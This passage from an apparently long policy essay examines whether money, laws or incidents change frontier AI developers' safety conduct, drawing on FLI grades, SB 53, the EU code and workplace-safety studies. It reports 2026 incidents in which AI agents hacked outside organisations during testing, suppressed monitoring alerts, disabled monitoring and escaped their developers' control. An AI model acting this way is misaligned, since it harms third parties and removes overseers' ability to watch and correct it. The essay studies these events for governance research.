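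The existential-safety grades also contain little information, because six of the nine companies failed and the grades don't distinguish those that did slightly more. Meta failed despite its great wealth and the fourth-best governance grade. FLI's reviewers considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

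Formal safety structures at other developers can also be weaker than they look. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, a power FLI recommends removing. FLI couldn't determine which internal body at Google DeepMind can stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. An independent Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board. But Anthropic also gave its seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* points out that four founders are enough to decide an ordinary issue. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one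 for AI safety. This structure can protect cautious founders from impatient investors, but it would do much less to restrain the founders if they stopped being cautious.

Some governance measures cost little but are hard for other reasons. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI made the same promise. Amodei wrote in November that evaluators had started work. Mowshowitz thinks neither company has delivered the full access it promised, because doing so would expose trade secrets. A richer company can more easily pay for evaluators, but it may also have more secrets to protect.

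### Weaker pause pledges at richer companies

Comparing a company with itself over time removes some of these problems, because its founders and legal structure stay largely the same. Anthropic is a useful case because its revenue rose so much, from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. It dropped its pause pledge in February 2026, during this growth.

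OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also retreated from their pledges, and some companies now make a pause depend on what competitors do. At least one FLI reviewer wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The four companies that retreated also have the four highest overall scores in the index, which is less surprising given that only companies that made such pledges could weaken them.

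Anthropic weakened its promise as it grew richer, which suggests that wealth alone does not make developers more willing to restrain themselves. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which caution depends on a developer's lead, explains the retreat better. The retreat is also evidence against the view that good governance is enough, because Anthropic has the best governance grade of the nine developers.

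However, a company could drop a pledge and still test its models more thoroughly than before, because a pledge describes what it would do in a situation that may never arise, not what it does now. Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos-class models in the same months that it gave up the pledge.

The companies haven't rejected pauses altogether. In June 2026 Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued that a meaningful pause needs several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions. The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude* reports that they thought a single company could pause more easily, but would mainly hand the lead to someone else. Within days of Anthropic, OpenAI also endorsed a conditional option to slow down, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. FLI objects that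 no company promised to go first and that nobody defined what would start or end a pause, or who would judge.

This position is consistent with the race model, where a rule that binds every developer lets the leader be more careful without losing. It is also convenient, because a company that will pause only if its American and Chinese competitors do the same can be fairly confident that it won't have to. We can't tell from the statements alone whether a developer means them, so its behaviour when it has to decide by itself is more informative.

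### What changed after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the cases. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On 30 July Anthropic said that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta reported a similar case on 5 August, and Google reported three on 18 September.

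OpenAI responded quickly. By 18 August it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, put its largest planned training run on hold, and introduced the monitoring system with the 20% overhead. None of this followed a new law or a sudden increase in revenue. But Constantin names another trigger besides the hack. On 7 August, a model called Astra did so well in internal tests that OpenAI couldn't rule out that it had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI may therefore have been reacting partly to what the new model could do.

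Anthropic reacted more slowly. In August it said it saw no need to slow down. A month later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a swarm of agents could attack targets nobody had told it to attack. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident "had happened to them".

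On 30 November, Amodei announced a set of voluntary measures, which Mathur details in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic was also pausing the general release of new advanced models.

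The staff figures are small compared with the whole company but large compared with the field. Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months was at least $33 billion, and Mint puts revenue per employee at $6.6 million, which implies a workforce of 5,000 or somewhat more. A hundred people would be about 2% of that workforce. But if Olson was roughly right that the whole field would fit on one aeroplane, of perhaps 300 seats, a hundred more people would increase the field by a third. This comparison is very loose because Olson and Anthropic probably don't count the same jobs.

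The incidents came before the change, but that doesn't show that they caused all of it. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no safety or security incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. This doesn't contradict his September essay, because an incident at OpenAI could have changed his view of the danger without anything new going wrong at Anthropic.

The measures came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Its initial public offering, the largest on record, raised $81 billion. The sale probably didn't pay for the measures, since the company already had more cash than it could quickly use. The Indian Express also reports that the October prospectus mentioned a delay in training a powerful new model because of security concerns. If this was the same delay, Anthropic had decided on it before it received the money.

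The prospect of federal legislation may also have influenced the measures. Amodei published them with an outline for a federal law and described them as first steps towards following it voluntarily. A company that wants Congress to adopt its proposal has a reason to show that the proposal is workable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presented the measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could reverse them if Congress never passes the law.

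The analysis should therefore include incidents as a third cause, alongside rules and money. A more capable model can earn more and also do more damage, so leaving incidents out of a regression would mix some of their effect into the estimated effect of money.

Incidents are easier to study than wealth in one respect, because they happen on a particular day. Google's case could help separate the effect of an incident from that of publicity. Its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired. If Google tightened its safeguards in May, the incident itself was probably enough, but if it waited until September, the publicity probably mattered more. A comparison group is hard to find, since every frontier developer knew about the Hugging Face hack within days of OpenAI's announcement.

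Anthropic's 6% estimate could serve as a baseline for a simpler test. It covers the week ending on 20 July, the day before OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. If Anthropic measured a week in early 2027 in the same way, the result would show whether safety's share of R&D compute had risen since the incidents or the new safety projects had grown only as fast as the rest of R&D.

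## What changed when AI laws and commitments took effect

Laws take effect on a particular day, so we can compare what developers did before and after. The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models began on 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Both mostly require companies to describe how they manage risk, to the public or a regulator, so they should affect disclosure first. Better disclosure may lead to safer conduct, but a company can also disclose more without changing what it does.

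### Most safety frameworks came before the laws

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The companies faced no penalty for breaking the promise. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published their frameworks in the month of the deadline. By December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with frameworks.

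The Seoul commitments seem to have affected at least the timing, since three of the world's largest companies probably didn't finish their frameworks in the same month by chance. But Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu) made the same promise, and neither has published a framework.

The count then stopped rising. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis that the AI governance research institute GovAI published after SB 53 took effect, also gives a total of twelve. All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's index already had a framework, so SB 53 could only change what their frameworks contained, and the flat count doesn't show that the law failed.

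Companies' practices also shaped the laws. GovAI notes that the early frameworks were a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares state bills with industry practice up to June 2026. It concludes that the most demanding bills failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

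In California, for example, state senator Scott Wiener's first bill on advanced AI, SB 1047, contained a section on third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because of the tech industry's objections, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left the audits out and passed. Immediate compliance with SB 53 would therefore be weak evidence that the law had changed anything, as with the White House accord.

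### Europe's duties are hard to observe

Shortly before the EU's duties for AI developers began, the European Commission published its voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed all of it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

xAI had put a draft framework online in February 2025 and published the final version in August, the month the duties began. The deadline may have hurried it along. But the final version, as Stelling and colleagues found, had lost the draft's danger thresholds. Anyone counting finished frameworks would record progress here, and anyone reading them would not.

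Google DeepMind expanded its framework on 22 September 2025 to cover manipulation, misalignment and large-scale use of models inside the company. The change came seven weeks after the EU's duties began and one week before Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to assess the risks of internal use. Google may have been complying early with one of these laws, or may have planned the change anyway. A study of SB 53 that used December 2025 as its baseline would count the expansion as something Google did without the law.

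Much of what the EU's rules produced isn't public. Signatories to the Code agree to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but they need to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. Mistral could therefore have sent the office a framework that FLI's reviewers have never seen. If so, its low score would partly reflect EU rules that favour disclosure to the regulator over publication.

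Companies also faced little threat of punishment for breaching these duties in the first year, because fines were not yet possible. No fine on a frontier developer under these rules has become public. Any effect in that year would have come from companies' expectations, concern for their reputations, or willingness to obey the law.

### What appeared around SB 53

California relies more on public documents. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a large developer must publish a framework each year that describes how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks and who is in charge of that work. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report on it. Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

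On 19 December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with California's AI safety law, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, on the day the Illinois House passed its AI safety bill. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), OpenAI designed the document to match the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois duties had not yet begun.

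The Future of Life Institute (FLI) found a similar pattern across the industry. As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks, and the new material covered matters that the laws require. This timing and content are the best available sign that the laws had an effect. But FLI judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

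At xAI, the gap between documents and conduct was especially wide. Like the others, it published a fuller framework, but FLI's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure linking a breach of xAI's danger thresholds to a decision about releasing the model. The company could therefore discover that a model had crossed a threshold and release it anyway, while still complying with its own framework.

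Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary safety framework, increased disclosure but loosened the limits on development. It came out on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that Anthropic would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one as good or better. But it would publish a roadmap of its safety plans and let outside experts review its risk reports. Such a change should raise Anthropic's score on a transparency scorecard and lower it on one that measures commitments.

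Revisions also became more frequent. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to the end of 2025, and then five between February and July 2026. Frequent updates may mean that a company is learning quickly or that its promises don't last long, and we can't tell which from the number of versions.

### What SB 53 can be expected to do

Not all of SB 53's supporters claim that it directly makes developers safer. In November, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a study of the law called *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The study describes the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the reasons for them, and government bodies check the claims.

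By that standard, a year of better documents would be a success even if no company had changed its tests. But the checking has hardly begun. Ziosi and colleagues consider several basic choices still open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Their study isn't wholly detached, since one of its writers has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports and another to Anthropic.

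A regression would usually code SB 53 as 0 before January 2026 and 1 afterwards. But if officials are still deciding what to require, the law is only partly in force in practice, and a small effect in 2026 would be weak evidence of its effect once officials apply it fully.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also supports disclosure. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is an argument about how to design a law, and it would hold even if SB 53 had achieved nothing yet.

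Wiener said in February that it was too soon to judge his law, SB 53, which had been in force for a month. He also said that companies' opposition showed it was "actually doing something". Opposition is a poor test, because it shows that a company expects a law to burden it, which can happen without any gain in safety. The test would also imply that SB 53 does more than the stricter Illinois law, since OpenAI raised concerns about SB 53 but later endorsed the Illinois law, which goes further by requiring annual independent audits.

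Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 and lobbied for its disclosure rules. By June 2026, within six months of the rules taking effect, Amodei no longer thought that transparency rules were enough. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he cited the company's experience with Mythos, whose hacking ability had shown that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. He now wanted mandatory outside testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models.

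### Did Anthropic write a weaker framework for the law?

Nathan Calvin complained in October, among other complaints about Anthropic, that it was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP. He added that this document has "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments", meaning the company's own use of its models before or without a public release.

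No one disputes the first part of the charge, that there are two documents. When Anthropic announced its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, it said the framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements. The RSP would remain voluntary and describe what the company considered best practice, even where that went beyond the law. California can therefore hold Anthropic to the compliance framework, but if the company breaks a promise that appears only in the RSP, it mainly risks its reputation.

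SB 53 gives companies a reason to separate their promises in this way, because it lets each developer write its own framework and then legally requires the developer to follow it. Suppose a company promises ten safety tests but usually runs nine. Once the promise becomes enforceable, the company can become safer by running the tenth test, or it can promise only nine. If it promises only nine, its testing stays the same, but an analyst who grades documents would report that the company had become less careful. A company with two frameworks can also keep the tenth test in the voluntary one.

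It is less certain whether the compliance framework is weaker in substance. Anthropic says that it covers hacking, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems, and loss of control, as well as the protection of model weights and the company's response to incidents. The company describes much of this as an evolution of what it had done for years. That scope is wide on paper, but Calvin's point is about how firmly the framework commits the company, and a company can write about a risk at length without promising any specific action.

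Calvin's claim about internal use would be the most serious if it were right, because the Hugging Face hack began during internal testing. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, so a framework that ignored the subject would probably break the law. A framework that described how Anthropic assesses the risk, but didn't limit what the company could do afterwards, might comply. Calvin didn't quote the framework in his list, and Amodei didn't deny the charge outright. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the compliance framework and the changes to the RSP as necessary for flexibility.

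That defence is reasonable for a field in which last year's tests can be useless this year, but it is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier claim that SB 53 would ensure safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". Two months afterwards, the company openly dropped its best-known commitment, the pledge to pause, which was in its voluntary document rather than the enforceable one. SB 53 makes it harder to secretly break a promise in the enforceable document, but a developer can still replace that promise with a weaker one if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

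### Accusations and a lawsuit

A disclosure law may still change conduct if companies expect to be caught breaking their promises. SB 53's critics doubt that companies will be caught often. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The state has to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips, and the attorney general's own suspicions.

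Whistleblowers may help less than the text of California's AI law first suggests. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The final law mainly covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who notices by chance that a colleague skipped a test may not qualify.

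The first prominent accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It considered the wording of the framework, which it had written itself, ambiguous and said that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. There is no public sign that California acted on the complaint.

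California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office alleged that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

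California's lawsuit against OpenAI is the most important enforcement action against a frontier developer so far, but it isn't clearly an effect of SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, one under the state's Unfair Competition Law and one for public nuisance. Both kinds of claim are much older than SB 53, so California could probably have brought a similar case without it. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support the first claim, because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair or fraudulent ones.

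SB 53's incident reports may not have helped much either. Under the law, a loss of control over a model is reportable if it causes death or injury, as are catastrophic harm and some cases of models deceiving their developers. A hack that injures nobody can fall outside all of these categories. According to the state's account, as summarised by IBTimes UK, OpenAI itself disclosed more than 80 cases in which agents had escaped its control during tests. Bonta's office had subpoenaed the company in October, so this information may have come from an ordinary investigation rather than an incident report.

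In the suit, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of the 80 cases counted as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. But the court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than the money. As of late November, no court had ruled on the claims.

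The suit may also affect what companies disclose. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. He also accused the company of a lack of transparency. Other developers could respond by supervising their agents better or by publishing less about how their agents misbehave. A drop in published incidents after the suit could result from either response.

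### A difference-in-differences with seven companies

Seven companies appear in both the summer 2025 edition of FLI's index, which came out just before the EU's duties began, and the summer 2026 edition. To compare their scores, we can treat the five American companies as regulated and the two Chinese ones as the comparison group.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
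| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |

The American companies improved by an average of 0.03 points and the Chinese ones by 0.18:

effect = 0.03 − 0.18 = −0.15

The estimated effect of the new laws on American developers' safety is slightly negative, but only when xAI is included. Without xAI, the American average is also 0.18 and the estimated effect is about zero.

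A permutation test gives a similar result. Of the 21 ways to choose two of the seven companies as the comparison group, 8 produce an estimate at least as negative as the real one. The p-value is therefore 8/21, or 0.38, so an estimate this low would not be unusual if the laws had no effect.

Whether regulation appears to have helped or harmed safety also depends on the starting date, even with the same index, companies and final scores. FLI's winter 2025 edition is a better baseline for SB 53 because it was the last one before the law took effect. From then until summer 2026, OpenAI fell by one grade step, Meta rose by one, xAI fell by two (from D to F), and Anthropic and Google DeepMind stayed where they were, so the American companies fell by an average of 0.4 steps. Z.ai fell by one step and DeepSeek by two, an average of 1.5. With this baseline, the estimated effect is 1.1 grade steps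 in favour of the American companies.

The main problem is that the Chinese companies aren't an unregulated group, and more editions of the index wouldn't solve it. The EU's AI Act applies to them if they offer models in Europe. California's law, as Mondaq points out, covers developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, although Z.ai and DeepSeek are probably too small to face its fullest duties. Companies can also copy practices from companies in other countries.

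China's rules also changed during this period. Requirements to label AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law with new provisions on AI took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53. If these rules raised the Chinese companies' scores, subtracting that increase from the change in the American companies' scores would hide an equal improvement caused by American or European law. At best, the calculation would compare the effects of two sets of new rules.

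There is also little reason to believe that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the laws. In FLI's first index, in December 2024, Zhipu got a D and Meta an F. By summer 2025, before either law's duties had begun, Zhipu had an F and Meta a D.

The scoring also changed. Some of the reviewers were different, and new reviewers may grade more harshly or more generously. The Future of Life Institute also added two indicators to the summer 2026 edition, on safety incidents and military use. If reviewers weighted all nine indicators in that domain equally, the two new ones could move a company's overall score by up to 0.16 points, which is as large as the whole estimated effect. The panel criticised several American companies for their military work, so a company's score could fall because the institute had started to assess military work the company was already doing.

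### A disclosure law with hundreds of employers

Even with more companies to study, researchers would need to be able to tell which ones had complied. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, shows this problem. Employers that use automated tools to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools for race and sex bias every year. They must also post the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool.

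For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for bias audits and notices to applicants at 391 employers. The students found audits from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices from 13. The study couldn't show how many employers were breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and each employer largely decides for itself whether its tool does so. An employer without an audit may be breaking the law, may have decided that its tool isn't covered, or may not use such a tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance".

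Nearly all the audits that employers did post reported impact ratios above 0.8, and American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below that as a warning sign. The impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. The law may have persuaded employers to abandon biased tools, which would mean fairer treatment for applicants. But employers with bad results could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them and posted nothing, in which case the posted audits would mislead applicants.

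SB 53 leaves less doubt about who must comply, because only a few well-known companies are large enough to face its fullest duties. Anyone can quickly check whether these companies have posted a framework. But each company has discretion over what it promises in the framework, and outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps those promises.

The number of possible violations found under Local Law 144 depended heavily on who checked. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. Frontier developers could face a similar second check in Illinois, where an outside auditor will have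 to examine each large developer every year, whether or not anyone has complained.

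## Evidence from other industries on regulation

The new AI laws cover too few developers for anyone to compare them yet with similar developers that the laws don't cover. Regulators of factories, building sites and power stations oversee many more firms, and some have made decisions that had little to do with each firm's wealth. Economists have used those decisions to measure how inspections, publicity and ongoing oversight affect safety.

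### Inspections by lottery

Simply comparing inspected and uninspected workplaces is misleading. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so the workplaces they visit have more injuries than others, which makes inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, whether or not an inspector comes, so inspections that follow a bad year look helpful.

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly selected firms with 409 others of similar size in the same industry and region. Relative to the comparison group, injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals,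 converted from logarithms to percentages, are about 2% to 16% for injuries and 8% to 40% for costs.

The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims because the logs employers keep for the safety agency are unreliable for this purpose. Inspectors often find the logs incomplete and order better ones, so recorded injuries can rise at a workplace that has become safer. Levine (2012) testified to Congress that after the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Incident reports under AI laws could mislead researchers in the same way.

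The inspections did no detectable harm to business. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. Levine estimated that inspections raised employment by 2.7% (95% interval −0.5% to 5.8%), payroll by 0.5% (−2% to 3%) and sales by 0.2% (−8.4% to 8.8%). The sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of several percent.

These firms averaged only 34 employees and were chosen by lottery, so wealth is unlikely to explain their improvement. The result counts against the strongest version of the resources explanation, in which a small firm can't become safer until it has more money. However, many workplace hazards are cheap to fix. Installing a missing guardrail costs far less than testing whether an AI model can help build a bioweapon.

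The lottery was also an imperfect experiment. A review by the US Department of Labor rates the study's causal evidence as only moderate, although Levine told Congress that randomised trials are the "gold standard". The researchers didn't know which firms had been in the draw, so they had to assemble the comparison group themselves. Inspectors had some discretion to skip firms picked by the lottery, and a few of those may have ended up in the comparison group. The reviewers were still confident that inspections caused at least part of the improvement, because the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand.

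The same three researchers later studied 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010, comparing those that OSHA randomly selected for inspection with those it didn't. According to Arnold Ventures, which funded the study, being selected reduced serious injuries by 3% over the year of selection and the next three. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the workplaces it selected, so the effect of an actual inspection was about 4%. Arnold Ventures called the evidence highly suggestive but not yet strong, because the p-value was 0.07.

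OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that were not drawn within the next three years, which makes the measured effect too small. The published version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger effect of 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years, or 9%. The longer period and the correction for later inspections probably explain most of the difference. Johnson and colleagues also estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most.

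Both studies measure the added effect of an inspection when all firms are already subject to the law. They don't count precautions firms took because they feared an inspection, or anything else they did to obey the law without being inspected. The full effect of workplace safety law could therefore be much larger than 9%.

California's SB 53 has no inspections like OSHA's. Illinois will come closer when its annual audits begin in 2028. But OSHA inspectors apply government standards and can issue fines, whereas auditors in Illinois will probably spend much of their time checking whether a developer follows its own framework. Illinois also won't choose developers for audits by lottery, because every large developer will need one.

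Levine warned in testimony about voluntary schemes, and the warning is relevant to AI codes and accords. OSHA reports that members of its Voluntary Protection Programs have injury rates far below their industry's average, but a workplace needs a below-average rate to join. If a group of average firms adopted the programs' methods and the methods had no effect, some firms would still have fewer injuries by luck. Only those firms could join, so members would seem to have improved after adopting the methods. The AI codes have no such entry test, but a similar bias could arise because developers that already follow most of a code's provisions have less to lose by signing it.

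### Bad publicity for a neighbour

OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of American workplaces a year, so most employers have little reason to expect a visit. In 2009 OSHA began to publicise the worst cases more systematically. It told its regional offices to send a press release to local newspapers and trade publications whenever an inspection led to a fine of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions.

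*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this cutoff for a regression discontinuity study of nearby employers, who were more likely to read about a $41,000 fine than a $39,000 one. OSHA told only its own staff about the cutoff, so employers had no reason to aim for a fine just below it. Johnson's 2017 working paper finds no bunching there and no effect at a series of made-up cutoffs.

The regional offices didn't follow the rule strictly. Johnson's *Online Appendix* reports that a fine above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by 24 percentage points and reduced violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km by 0.40 per inspection over the next three years. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 gives the effect of a press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. Inspectors found an average of 2.3 violations at the comparison workplaces, so this is a reduction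 of 73%.

The effect was smaller over longer distances. The intervals in this table are approximate and come from the standard errors in the appendix.

| Workplaces in the same sector within | Fewer violations per inspection | 95% interval | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1.68 | 0.4 to 2.9 | 73% |
| 10 km | 0.84 | 0.04 to 1.6 | 37% |
| 25 km | 0.81 | 0.3 to 1.4 | 37% |
| 50 km | 0.66 | 0.2 to 1.2 | 30% |

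People usually quote the 73% reduction, but the data are also consistent with a reduction of about 19%. The top of the interval is above 2.3, which would mean removing more violations than there were. We can be fairly confident that press releases improved compliance, but much less confident about how much.

Employers might have learned to pass inspections without making work safer, so Johnson's working paper also counted the inspections that OSHA opened after a death or the hospitalisation of at least three workers. A fine above the cutoff reduced these by 0.13 per group of neighbouring workplaces over three years, which is 47% of the comparison average (p = 0.04). This suggests that injuries fell, but the size of the estimate isn't credible. Only about a quarter of those fines led to an additional press release, so the estimate, taken literally, implies that one press release prevented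 more serious accidents than the neighbours would otherwise have had.

Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The working paper, which counted only employers within 5 km, gave a figure of at least 40. Both figures are based on violations, and injuries may respond much less. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) cites research in which a typical inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. In the federal lottery, an inspection reduced serious injuries by only 9%. The studies covered different workplaces, so the comparison is loose, but it is a reason to be careful with AI scorecards, which mostly measure practice and rarely harm.

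Employers who changed their behaviour after another company's bad press more likely feared for their own reputations than learned from the press release which rules OSHA was enforcing. If they had been learning about enforcement, they should mainly have fixed the kinds of violation that the press release described, but other violations fell just as much. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson works, reports that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations.

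Workers seem to matter even more than customers. Where unions were strong, a press release led to 1.8 fewer violations per inspection at workplaces within 10 km, but where unions were weak, the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. Workers can use bad publicity to demand safer conditions, but apparently only if they have some bargaining power.

AI researchers have bargaining power without a union because developers compete hard to hire them, and Amodei's "race to the top" relies partly on this. But a factory worker who demands a guardrail is protecting himself, while most victims of a dangerous AI model would be strangers to its builders. Researchers may therefore push less hard for safety than Johnson's union members did.

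Johnson's findings may not apply to SB 53, even though the law relies mainly on disclosure. OSHA publicised violations that its own inspectors had found, whereas SB 53 mostly makes developers publish their own accounts of what they do, which they can make flattering. California's lawsuit against OpenAI is closer to an OSHA press release, because the state publicly accuses the company and details the alleged failures. But the lawsuit's effect can't be studied the way Johnson studied OSHA's press releases. He needed some employers who were unlikely to have seen the news, and every frontier developer heard about the lawsuit at once.

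### Nuclear plants under new owners

Nuclear power resembles frontier AI more closely than factory work does, because the accidents people fear most are rare and catastrophic. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, after many American electricity markets opened to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover their costs, but the new owners sold electricity at market prices and kept the profit, so some policymakers feared that they would neglect safety to save money.

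The sales changed the financial incentives of the nuclear plants' owners, but the plants remained under federal safety oversight. This makes the sales useful for studying how incentives and regulation interact. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at those that weren't, and found that safety improved after the sales.

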